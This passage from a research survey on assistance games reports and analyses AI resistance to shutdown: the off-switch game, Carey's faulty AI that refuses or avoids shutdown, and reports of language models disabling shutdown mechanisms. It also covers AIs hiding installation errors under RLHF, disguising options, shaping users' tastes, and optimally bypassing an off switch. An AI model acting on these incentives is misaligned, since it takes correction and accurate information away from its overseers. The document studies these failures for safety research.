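If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the best cloned model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15 per cent, compared with about one in 1,000 for AlphaZero and about one in 200,000 for PPO. Knowing that a builder wants to finish the house helps very little in predicting the next block, because the same blocks can be placed in many different orders at about the same speed. Training a model only for reward does not favour the order that people use.

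The cloned models predicted each step well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate, as they did for the cloned cooks. Planning corrects much of this, because a simulated builder that can see the finished house can still find a useful next block in an unfamiliar situation. The model that combined planning with all the recordings predicted only slightly less accurately than the best cloned model and built at nearly the same pace as people.

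A human model with low prediction error can still be a poor training partner if it works at the wrong pace. A partner that finishes almost the whole house in five minutes leaves the assistant little to do, while one that rarely finishes may make the assistant look more useful than it is.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all the other models, for 100 episodes per pair. Most assistants reduced the number of actions their partner had to take without lowering the share of the house completed. The models that combined cloning with planning produced the best assistants overall. This test shows whether an assistant can work with a partner it did not train with, but all the partners were simulated. The assistant in the later human study had trained with the last model in the table, so that study can't show how much less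 it would have helped people if it had trained with another model.

### Simulated users for language models

A language-model assistant trained in an assistance game would need a human model too. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training such assistants on whole conversations, with a second language model prompted to act like someone who wants a given task done. The designer could also fine-tune this simulated user on real chats, which would add human habits to a model that already has a goal. Planning and cloning complement each other in a similar way in the Minecraft builder.

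Laidlaw and colleagues argue that using a third model to judge the result against the task description reduces the assistant's incentive to deceive. If the assistant persuades the simulated user that a faulty program works, the user may be satisfied, but the judge still gives a low reward. For coding tasks, a set of tests could replace the judge. If the user could see only some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

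However, this protection depends on the quality of the judge or the tests. An assistant can still gain by misleading the judge, and it has no reason to write readable code if the tests check only the program's output. The task description also has to include what the person cares about during the task. McDonald and Gonzalez's players wanted to control their partner as well as deliver dishes, and a judge that looks only at the finished task would miss this.

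If the simulated user copies the whole task description into its first message, θ is no longer hidden, and the assistant never learns to ask about it. If the simulated user is too patient, the assistant learns to ask too often. Suppose an assistant completes a vague request correctly 60 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent if the user first answers a question. If simulated users always answer, the assistant learns to ask every time. But if 40 per cent of real users leave when they get a question instead of a result, asking succeeds only 0.6 × 90 = 54 per cent of the time. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than a third of users leave.

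A designer could look for such errors by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. As with the Minecraft builders, the designer would need to check both how well the model predicts a user's next message and whether simulated users match real ones in how much they reveal at the start, how often they answer questions, and when they give up. Since people may change these habits once they know the assistant, the comparison should include conversations with the newly trained version.

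## What a single, fixed and known goal leaves out

A simulated chat user has one task description, which stays the same throughout the conversation. The definition of an assistance game likewise assumes a single reward parameter θ that never changes and belongs to one person, who knows it. It also assumes that the AI's prior includes the true θ and that some reward function describes what the person wants. If any of these assumptions is false, the AI may give worse help and may stop accepting correction.

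### Why an uncertain AI lets people switch it off

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the owner, and a 20 per cent chance that the pile contains something important, in which case throwing it out is worth −20. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

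Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this kind of choice. Acting at once earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting earns 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the robot then throws out the papers only when that helps. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π_H(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is what the action is worth to the human and π_H(U) is the probability that the human allows it. In this example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

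Waiting is worthwhile only if the human's decision depends on U. If a toddler pressed the switch half the time whatever was in the pile, waiting would earn only 2, and the robot should act. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting earns 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait if e is below one third. If the robot is 98 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting earns 9.4 and waiting earns 9.8 − 10.2e, so it should wait only if e is below about 4 per cent. A robot that is completely sure should defer only to an owner who never makes mistakes.

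For a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² · E[π_H′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π_H′ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

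A robot with no information about the owner's wishes has no basis for choosing which plan to propose, so more uncertainty is not always better. In the paper's simulations, the average reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the reward, and the reduction was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

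The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines longer games. (An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.) In one 100-round example, action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1. The AI proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI would obey in a one-round game, but with more rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing and propose b in the next round. The post suggests letting the human also answer "wait". The AI then has no reason to ignore a shutdown order, because the human would have said "wait" if another action were worth trying.

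Asking also takes the human's time, so a robot that is sure enough should act without asking, as in the pie example. The post doesn't treat this as a clear failure, since a robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be useless.

### A prior that excludes the truth

These results assume that the AI's belief about U is correct given its evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes the belief wrong. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows its value. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The human recommends an action, and the AI decides which to take.

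In one game out of ten, the AI's reward function contains a sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This faulty AI expects to earn either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. Learning the true θ doesn't help, because the AI has the wrong formula for turning θ into a reward. In 5 per cent of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which reduces the average reward by 2.5. All the other games together can add at most 1.45, so the human expects to lose at least 1.05.

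Carey then tries adding a shutdown order, which leads to a reward of 0 if the AI obeys it:

| What the designer builds | What a faulty AI does | Can the human expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown order that the AI may refuse | refuses | no |
| A hard-coded shutdown | shuts down | yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can avoid the situation in which the order works | avoids it | no |
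| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does a working AI | no |
| Compensation for the reward lost by shutting down, if avoiding the order costs the AI a little | shuts down | yes |
| The same compensation, if avoiding the order gains the AI a little | avoids the order | no |

The hard-coded shutdown works because the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI ignores the advice. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the AI expects people to order a shutdown by mistake now and then, so a faulty AI has an incentive to avoid the order if it can. Giving the AI exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on removes most of this incentive. Even then, a small gain, such as the chance to reuse the parts of the shutdown button, is enough to change its decision.

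A designer can also make the robot wait by widening its prior to include a small probability of serious harm. Suppose the household robot is 99 per cent sure that throwing out the papers is worth 10, but keeps a 1 per cent probability that it has badly misunderstood the owner and that the action is worth −100. Acting then has an expected value of 8.9, compared with about 9.4 for waiting for an owner who makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time.

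Carey doubts that designers can do this for everything that matters. No computer can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, and the approximations used instead can also contain errors. He argues for systems that obey shutdown orders as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest has faults. His own table shows how hard that is, because a correct shutdown module achieves nothing if the rest of the system can avoid it.

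An AI may also stop deferring after it has learned all it can. One commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* imagines an AI that is certain someone loves vanilla ice cream and treats their request for chocolate as a bias. This does little harm if the AI is right, but if its prior ruled out a love of chocolate, no request will ever change its belief. Other commenters suggest including many different models of the human in the prior, or using inference methods designed to cope with wrong models.

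### Goals that the AI can change

In the assistance POMDP, the factor 1[θ′ = θ] keeps the goal fixed. A designer can replace it with a rule P(θ′ | θ, s, a_R) for how the goal changes. If someone gradually comes to prefer tea to coffee for reasons unrelated to the AI, inference becomes harder, but the AI can still track the goal as it would any other hidden variable. Preferences also change in the repeated games described earlier, but the guarantee there holds only if the players don't influence those preferences.

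If the AI's actions affect θ′, the designer has to decide which version of the goal counts. Suppose an AI chooses what to show someone for 100 evenings. The person gets a reward of 3 from an evening of long articles and 1 from an evening of angry video clips. After ten evenings of clips, their taste changes, and from then on they get 1 from articles and 6 from clips.

| Whose taste counts | Articles every evening | Clips every evening |
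|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | 300 | 100 |
| The person's on each evening | 300 | 550 |
| The person's at the end | 300 | 600 |

An AI that maximises the reward the person gets each evening will change their taste, because the new taste is easier to satisfy. It can infer θ perfectly at every step and still do this. Judging everything by the initial taste prevents this, but it also counts against changes people are glad of. Someone who found the violin boring at first and later came to love it would get no help with practising. If the AI needs approval from both the person's earlier and later selves, it still has to refuse to help.

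In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem as what they call a dynamic-reward MDP. They compare eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve a person whose goals change. Each definition either allows influence that the person may not want or makes the AI too cautious. They also find that a shorter planning horizon can partly help. In the example, an AI that looks only one evening ahead shows articles, since 3 is more than 1. But it can't help with anything whose benefits take a month to appear.

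Asking for permission doesn't settle the question either. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant that builds so much emotional rapport with its users that they approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Their consent is explicit, but it rests on trust that the assistant's behaviour produced. The off-switch game leaves this out because, in the game, the action's value to the human doesn't depend on how the robot presents it.

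### Goals the human has to discover

People may also start without knowing their goal. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) changes the assistance game so that neither player sees θ and only the human observes the rewards. The original game is the special case in which the first reward reveals θ to the human.

In one example, a person has never tried tea or coffee and doesn't know which they prefer. Their preferred drink gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and making a drink themselves reduces the reward by 0.1. A robot that assumes the person knows their preference waits for them to make a drink on the first day, then serves that drink every day after. Since the person chose at random, that drink has a 50% chance of being the wrong one. Over 15 days, the expected total reward is 7.4, compared with 13.0 if the robot does nothing.

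The best robot makes a drink itself on the first day, so that the person finds out what they like. It lets the person make the second day's drink, then serves that drink from the third day on. The expected total is 14.4. When the person would otherwise stick to the first drink they tried, a trained robot served both drinks before letting them choose. When the person made the wrong drink 20 per cent of the time, it watched for at least two days before taking over.

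The two-player problem becomes much harder when the human privately observes a new reward at every step, because the coordinator has to account for everything the human might remember. Chan shows that the AI's own problem is still an ordinary POMDP if the designer knows the human's policy and adds the human's memory to the hidden state.

This repair adds to the human model described earlier for people who are still learning their preferences. It works best when people experience the reward soon after the choice. Someone can find out in two days whether they like tea but may need decades to find out whether they chose the right career, and by then the AI has few decisions left to improve.

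### Goals that no reward function can rank

A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Spizzirri argues that human values can't always be compared this way. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. For example, an online content moderator has to weigh free expression against users' safety. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for an AI to learn, however many decisions it observes.

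The AI could keep a separate reward function for each value and reject only options that are worse than another by every measure. But Spizzirri points out that it still has to choose among the rest. It can use some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, though asking is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

A defender of reward functions could reply that human content moderators also have to choose, and that if two options are incomparable, an arbitrary choice between them is not a mistake. They could add that a reward function only has to rank the options in a particular task, not represent all of someone's values. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. His criticism applies mainly to autonomous systems whose specification stops changing while the system changes the world.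 An AI in an assistance game does keep revising its belief about θ, but it can never consider a goal outside Θ.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that RLHF can weaken an AI's reason to defer to people. In RLHF, people usually have to choose one of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose differently on different days. The AI then infers that this person makes mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to them.

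Suppose someone torn between a job near their parents and a job abroad picks each half the time. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for one job would decide the matter. But suppose a raise worth 1 unit of reward makes them choose the better-paid job only 51 per cent of the time. An AI that uses the Boltzmann model must then conclude that β is about 0.04, and so that the person chooses almost at random.

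If the household robot applies this β to the pile of papers, it expects the owner to approve a useful clear-out 60 per cent of the time and a harmful one 31 per cent of the time. With the original odds of 80 to 20, the expected reward is about 3.5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so the robot throws out the papers without asking. But the owner might be perfectly reliable about papers and uncertain only about the jobs.

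Letting people say that they can't compare two options stops the AI from mistaking a hard choice for carelessness. The AI can then represent their preferences with a set of reward functions and treat one option as better only if every function ranks it higher. When the functions rank the options differently, the AI can ask the person or leave the decision to them, but it still has to choose when nobody is available.

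Benavoli and colleagues also drop the assumption that enough small gains can make up for any loss. They propose that an AI compare its options first by whether they obey a shutdown order, and only then by how well they serve the task, so that no number of finished tasks could outweigh an ignored order. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. An AI that followed the proposed ranking would not do this, but a programming error like the one in Carey's example could still reverse the ranking.

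### Several people with different goals

In the variants of the off-switch game that Benavoli and colleagues study, a single human has no incentive to lie to the AI about their preferences. If the AI serves several people, each may gain by misleading it.

Suppose Anna wants her office at 20 degrees and Ben wants his at 24, and each person's loss is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and their ideal. On the first day they work in separate rooms, and each sets the temperature of their own. For the next four days they share a room, and an AI keeps it at the average of the two settings, which minimises their total loss if each chose their ideal temperature on the first day.

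If both are honest, the shared room is at 22 degrees and Ben loses 4 a day, or 16 in all. If Ben sets his own room to 26, he loses 4 on the first day, but the shared room is then at 23 degrees and he loses only 1 a day, for a total of 8. Anna has the same incentive. When each responds as well as possible to the other, Anna sets her room to 16 degrees and Ben sets his to 28. The shared room is back at 22, and each loses 32 instead of 16.

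Fickinger and colleagues study a similar game, in which several people first act for themselves and a robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. Giving a false demonstration reduces a person's own reward in the first stage, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this loss discourages people from misleading the robot. In the office, the loss limits Ben's exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. If Anna is honest and she and Ben share the room for N days, his best exaggeration is 4N/(4 + N) degrees, which is 0.8 degrees for one day and approaches 4 as N grows.

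A different rule can sometimes remove the incentive to misreport. If a third colleague wants 21 degrees, the AI can set the room to the median of the three settings. Ben's honest setting is already above the median, so raising it would not change the temperature. But the median doesn't reflect how much discomfort each person suffers, and the rule works only because everyone prefers temperatures closer to their ideal. For choices among three or more options with no such order, a theorem of voting theory shows that every rule based on people's rankings either gives someone a reason to misreport, makes one person a dictator, or prevents some option from ever winning.

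Even when people are honest, the AI needs a common scale to add up their rewards. If Ben's rewards were all ten times as large, his best choices would be the same, but his wishes would count for ten times as much in the sum. The designer has to decide how to compare one person's discomfort with another's.

### Helping by increasing the person's influence

An AI can avoid many of these problems by not inferring a reward function at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which they define for a state s as

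E(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s).

I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the final state S_T from the person's next T actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing those actions. In a predictable world, this maximum equals the logarithm of the number of final states the person can reach. A person who is boxed in has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot moves one block so that the person can reach eight squares, the person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

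Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and the AI can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| What the AI does | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
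| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all the squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the AI put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the AI no further evidence, so the block stayed there. The empowering AI avoided this but took longer to free the person. Goal inference still worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

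Computing empowerment exactly takes too long for real-time use, so for a study with 20 people the researchers simulated ten random futures from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft at a site that their AI copilot couldn't see. They succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts with a copilot trained partly for empowerment, compared with 17 per cent with an otherwise similar copilot (p < 0.0001). The empowering copilot steadied the craft, and participants agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also felt more in control, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

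When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the person from landing. It was following its objective correctly, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures empowerment by how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, rather than by the most influence they could have. It trains a neural network to predict later states with and without knowledge of the person's current action, and rewards the assistant when the action makes a large difference to the prediction. The paper also proves that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, any state is reachable and the planning horizon is long enough, the average reward has a lower bound that rises with empowerment. That average is over people whose goals are spread evenly across all possible states, so the theorem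 doesn't guarantee that more empowerment helps a particular person with a particular goal.

In grids with five or more blocks, the new method did much better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The next table gives scores in Overcooked with a cloned human player.

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
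|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without human participants, the new method outscored both competing methods in every kitchen, but those methods did poorly. Both scored lower than random actions in Cramped Room, and reward inference was barely better than random in Asymmetric Advantages. The results therefore don't show that empowerment beats reward inference that works well.

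One episode in Coordination Ring shows how this objective differs from helping to make soup. The assistant waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead makes the human's action matter more, even when following is not the fastest way to finish a soup.

People often want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who choose to have a child, which limits where they can travel on holiday. An assistant that maximised their influence might discourage them from having the child. Someone who asks an AI to lock away their cigarettes also wants fewer options. The paper also notes that the designer has to choose whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an AI that reduces a chosen person's influence.

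Empowerment doesn't require a prior over goals, but the designer still has to decide which futures count as different and how far ahead to look. A person who can reach eight identical empty rooms has three bits of empowerment, while one who can reach only their own bed has none, even if they want to sleep. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their grid, an AI that had blocked the goal by mistake could switch to increasing empowerment, and it would then move the block and let the person through.

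## When the human cannot see everything

The owner in the off-switch game always knows what is in the pile of papers. But suppose they made the pile years ago, and the robot has just looked through it. If the owner says "go ahead", they may want to get rid of everything in it, or they may have forgotten that it contains their birth certificate. The basic assistance game leaves out the second possibility, because both players see the whole state of the world and the AI is missing only θ, which the human knows.

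### Beliefs as well as goals

A human who sees only part of the world follows a policy π_H(a_H | h_H, θ), where h_H is the history of their own observations and actions. The AI usually can't see h_H, so it has to interpret each action by averaging over what the human may have seen.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the owner cares about some old letters in the pile and, independently, an even chance that the owner remembers they are there. Only an owner who cares and remembers will object. If the owner says "go ahead", the robot should lower its probability that the owner cares from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot that assumes the owner knows what is in the pile would lower it to zero.

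RLHF has the same problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models people who compare two pieces of work by the reward they believe each one earned. Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if people had seen everything, so it trains the AI to do what looks good to them. In one example, an AI installs software and can discard error messages before the user sees them. If the user tends to assume the installation worked when no errors appear, the AI learns to hide its errors.

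A designer can include people's beliefs in the human model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that people thought had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows what people believed, the AI can count their approval as approval of grasping. But beliefs can also leave the goal ambiguous. Suppose users believe that every program that looks polished is also secure, and they value such programs at 5. The AI can't tell whether they value polish at 4 and security at 1, or the reverse. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

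### A game with two private views

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study a game in which both players may have a limited view. A partially observable assistance game is an assistance game with a set of possible observations for each player and a rule

O(o_H, o_R | s′, a_H, a_R),

which gives the probability that the human observes o_H and the AI observes o_R when their actions lead to state s′. Each player acts on its own history, and either player's action can change what the other sees.

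Emmons and colleagues ask whether an AI that shares the human's reward would ever limit what the human sees. They call an action observation-interfering if the AI could give the human more information with another action that has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a reading of 37.4 degrees is more informative than the same reading rounded to 37, because the rounded reading can be worked out from the original but not the reverse.

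Suppose first that the AI has no private information, meaning that its observations follow from the human's. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies then has the AI never interfere. In their example, an AI tries to install a software library on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The machine keeps a log only if the AI turns logging on. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, the experiment earns −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. With a log, the user runs it only after a success, and the team earns 0.5 on average. The optimal AI therefore reveals its errors, whereas the AI trained with RLHF learned to hide them.

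The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the AI interferes. If the AI switches to the more informative action, the human can disregard the extra information and act exactly as before, so the team loses nothing.

### Hiding options as a message

An AI that knows something the human doesn't may have a reason to interfere. In another example, a user looks at a list of versions of a library, only some of which work with the user's other software. The AI knows which ones work, but it can only remove versions from the list. If there are four versions and one works, a user who sees the full list picks it a quarter of the time. If the AI removes the other three, the user always picks it. In this game, the AI interferes in every optimal pair of policies.

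This seems to contradict a classic theorem that free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by considering the AI's whole policy as well as its individual actions. A user who knows only that the AI removed three versions learns less from the shorter list than from the full one. But a user who also knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that don't work can tell from the shorter list which one does. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the AI doesn't interfere at the policy level.

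The policy-level definition also covers failing to act. If an AI knows a door is locked but doesn't visibly try it, this can count as interference, because trying it would have shown the human that it was locked.

A user who doesn't know about the filter will still install the right version, but may believe the other three aren't available. The AI wouldn't need the filter if it could tell the user which version works. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can send the human everything it has observed without reducing the reward, some optimal pair has no interfering actions. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

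### Faking a choice to learn a preference

The AI can also have a reason to interfere when the human has private information. In a third example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, one from Intel and the other from AMD, and the user earns 1 for choosing their preferred brand. Later the AI chooses a computer for another job, and earns 10 for the team if it correctly guesses whether the user prefers graphics processors or ordinary ones.

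The user's choice between Intel and AMD gives the AI no information about this second preference. But the AI can learn it by making one of the two computers look as if it had graphics processors and observing which one the user chooses. The average results below use the paper's rewards and assume that all preferences are equally likely.

| What happens in the first choice | First job | Second job | Total |
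|---|---|---|---|
| User sees the real computers and picks the preferred brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| AI disguises one computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| User sees the real computers and signals with a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| User picks the preferred brand and tells the AI the other preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the code could be that the user picks the first computer if they prefer graphics processors and the second if they don't. With such a code, the two players do as well as they can without messages, and the AI doesn't interfere. But Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that a user would follow a code over an immediate preference. If the user acts naively, choosing whatever gives the best immediate reward, the AI's best response is to disguise a computer, which counts as interference at the policy level too.

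Letting the AI send messages to the human doesn't remove this incentive, because the AI needs information that only the human has. If both can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the human acts naively and the AI doesn't interfere. Emmons and colleagues agree that asking is reasonable for a single decision, but they focus on assistants that make many decisions, and constant questions from them would be a burden.

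### When a summary beats the manual

The third incentive arises from human error, even if neither player has private information. For example, a user has to choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better option. A user who reads the summary therefore expects the better option to be worth 4 on average.

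A perfectly rational user always picks the better option and earns 4 on average either way. For a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1, the results differ:

| What the user reads | Difference between the options, as the user sees it | Chance of picking the better option | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Manual, both cases together | | | 3.862 |
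| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The AI should show the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β above zero, there is a game without private information in which the AI has to interfere, at the level of both its actions and its policy. They explain the example by people being more likely to misread a long manual, but the manual's length does not enter the calculation. The effect comes entirely from the Boltzmann model, in which people are careless when they know little is at stake. If real users follow a manual's recommendation however small the difference, the AI has no reason to withhold it.

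The best choice also depends on β, and in this example the summary is better only if β is above about 0.77. If the AI assumes β = 1 for a user whose β is 0.5, it shows the summary and the user earns 3.52 on average, compared with 3.71 with the manual. This loss of 0.19 is nearly three times what the user gains from the summary when β is in fact 1. Emmons and colleagues also prove that in any single decision, a user who is error-prone enough (has a low enough β) does at least as well with more information.

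### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopper who chooses one of five products. Each product's worth is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper sees the first number for every product the AI doesn't hide, and the AI sees the second number for some of the products. The shopper picks among the visible products by the Boltzmann rule, using only the first number. The AI can't send messages, so it does best to hide the products whose second numbers it expects to be lowest. Hiding products passes on some of what the AI knows, but it also removes options the shopper might have recognised as good.

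They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the AI saw two of the second numbers, it did best to hide four products from a shopper who chose almost at random, which meant making the choice itself. With more reliable shoppers, hiding too many products reduced the reward. The game can also be solved exactly for shoppers at the two extremes:

| Products hidden | Shopper picks at random | Shopper always picks the highest visible number |
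|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Emmons and colleagues also varied how many of the second numbers the AI saw. When it saw none, each product it hid lowered the reward. The more numbers it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, but hiding too many was still harmful. If the AI sees all five numbers and the shopper is perfectly reliable, it does best to hide two or three products, for an average reward of 1.42. Telling the shopper the five numbers instead would work better, with an average of about 1.48, provided that communicating doesn't itself reduce the reward. The experiment covers only one game and had no human participants.

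### Working around the off switch

Private information also weakens the AI's reason to let people switch it off. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an AI has code that deletes files. The user knows which operating system version is running, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

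| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the team earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The team earns more, (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The optimal AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. If the AI could tell the user which type of code it has, it could always ask, and the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, earning the team an average of 2.

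Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make every decision. When neither player does, a better-informed human doesn't always get more control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the AI does better to run one of the two types of code without asking, so the user decides less often, though the average reward rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send one more kind of message can also make it ask less often.

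More information never lowers the reward if both players act optimally, but it can if the user ignores what the AI reveals by asking. In the first example, asking reveals that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about, so bypassing the off switch can be undesirable even if it is optimal in the game.

### What a shared reward guarantees

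Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because the AI's performance depends on the true reward rather than on human feedback. The logging example supports this for deception that makes the AI's work look better than it is. Hiding a failed installation doesn't make it succeed, so the AI gains nothing by hiding it.

But an AI that shares the user's reward may still mislead the user for the user's own benefit. In the example with the two computers, the AI shows the user a graphics processor that doesn't exist. Emmons and colleagues nevertheless call this interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the AI's policy and the rules of the game can still hold calibrated beliefs, so that things they consider 70 per cent likely are true 70 per cent of the time. Interference makes such a user less certain, but it doesn't systematically mislead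 them.

Few real users know an assistant's policy. Assuming that they do would also remove the problem with RLHF, since Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy could give correct feedback without observing anything. The two approaches therefore differ in the reward the AI pursues. An AI in an assistance game has no reason to mislead people about things that don't affect the reward, but it has a reason to be truthful about them only if the reward function includes people's wish to know the truth. Even a small weight on that wish can matter. In the manual example, the summary's advantage is only 0.07, so the AI should show the manual to anyone who values seeing it at 0.1.

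Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, and expect real assistants to interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons. They suggest designing systems that disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the library example, the AI could add a note under the list saying that it has hidden three incompatible versions and offering to show them.
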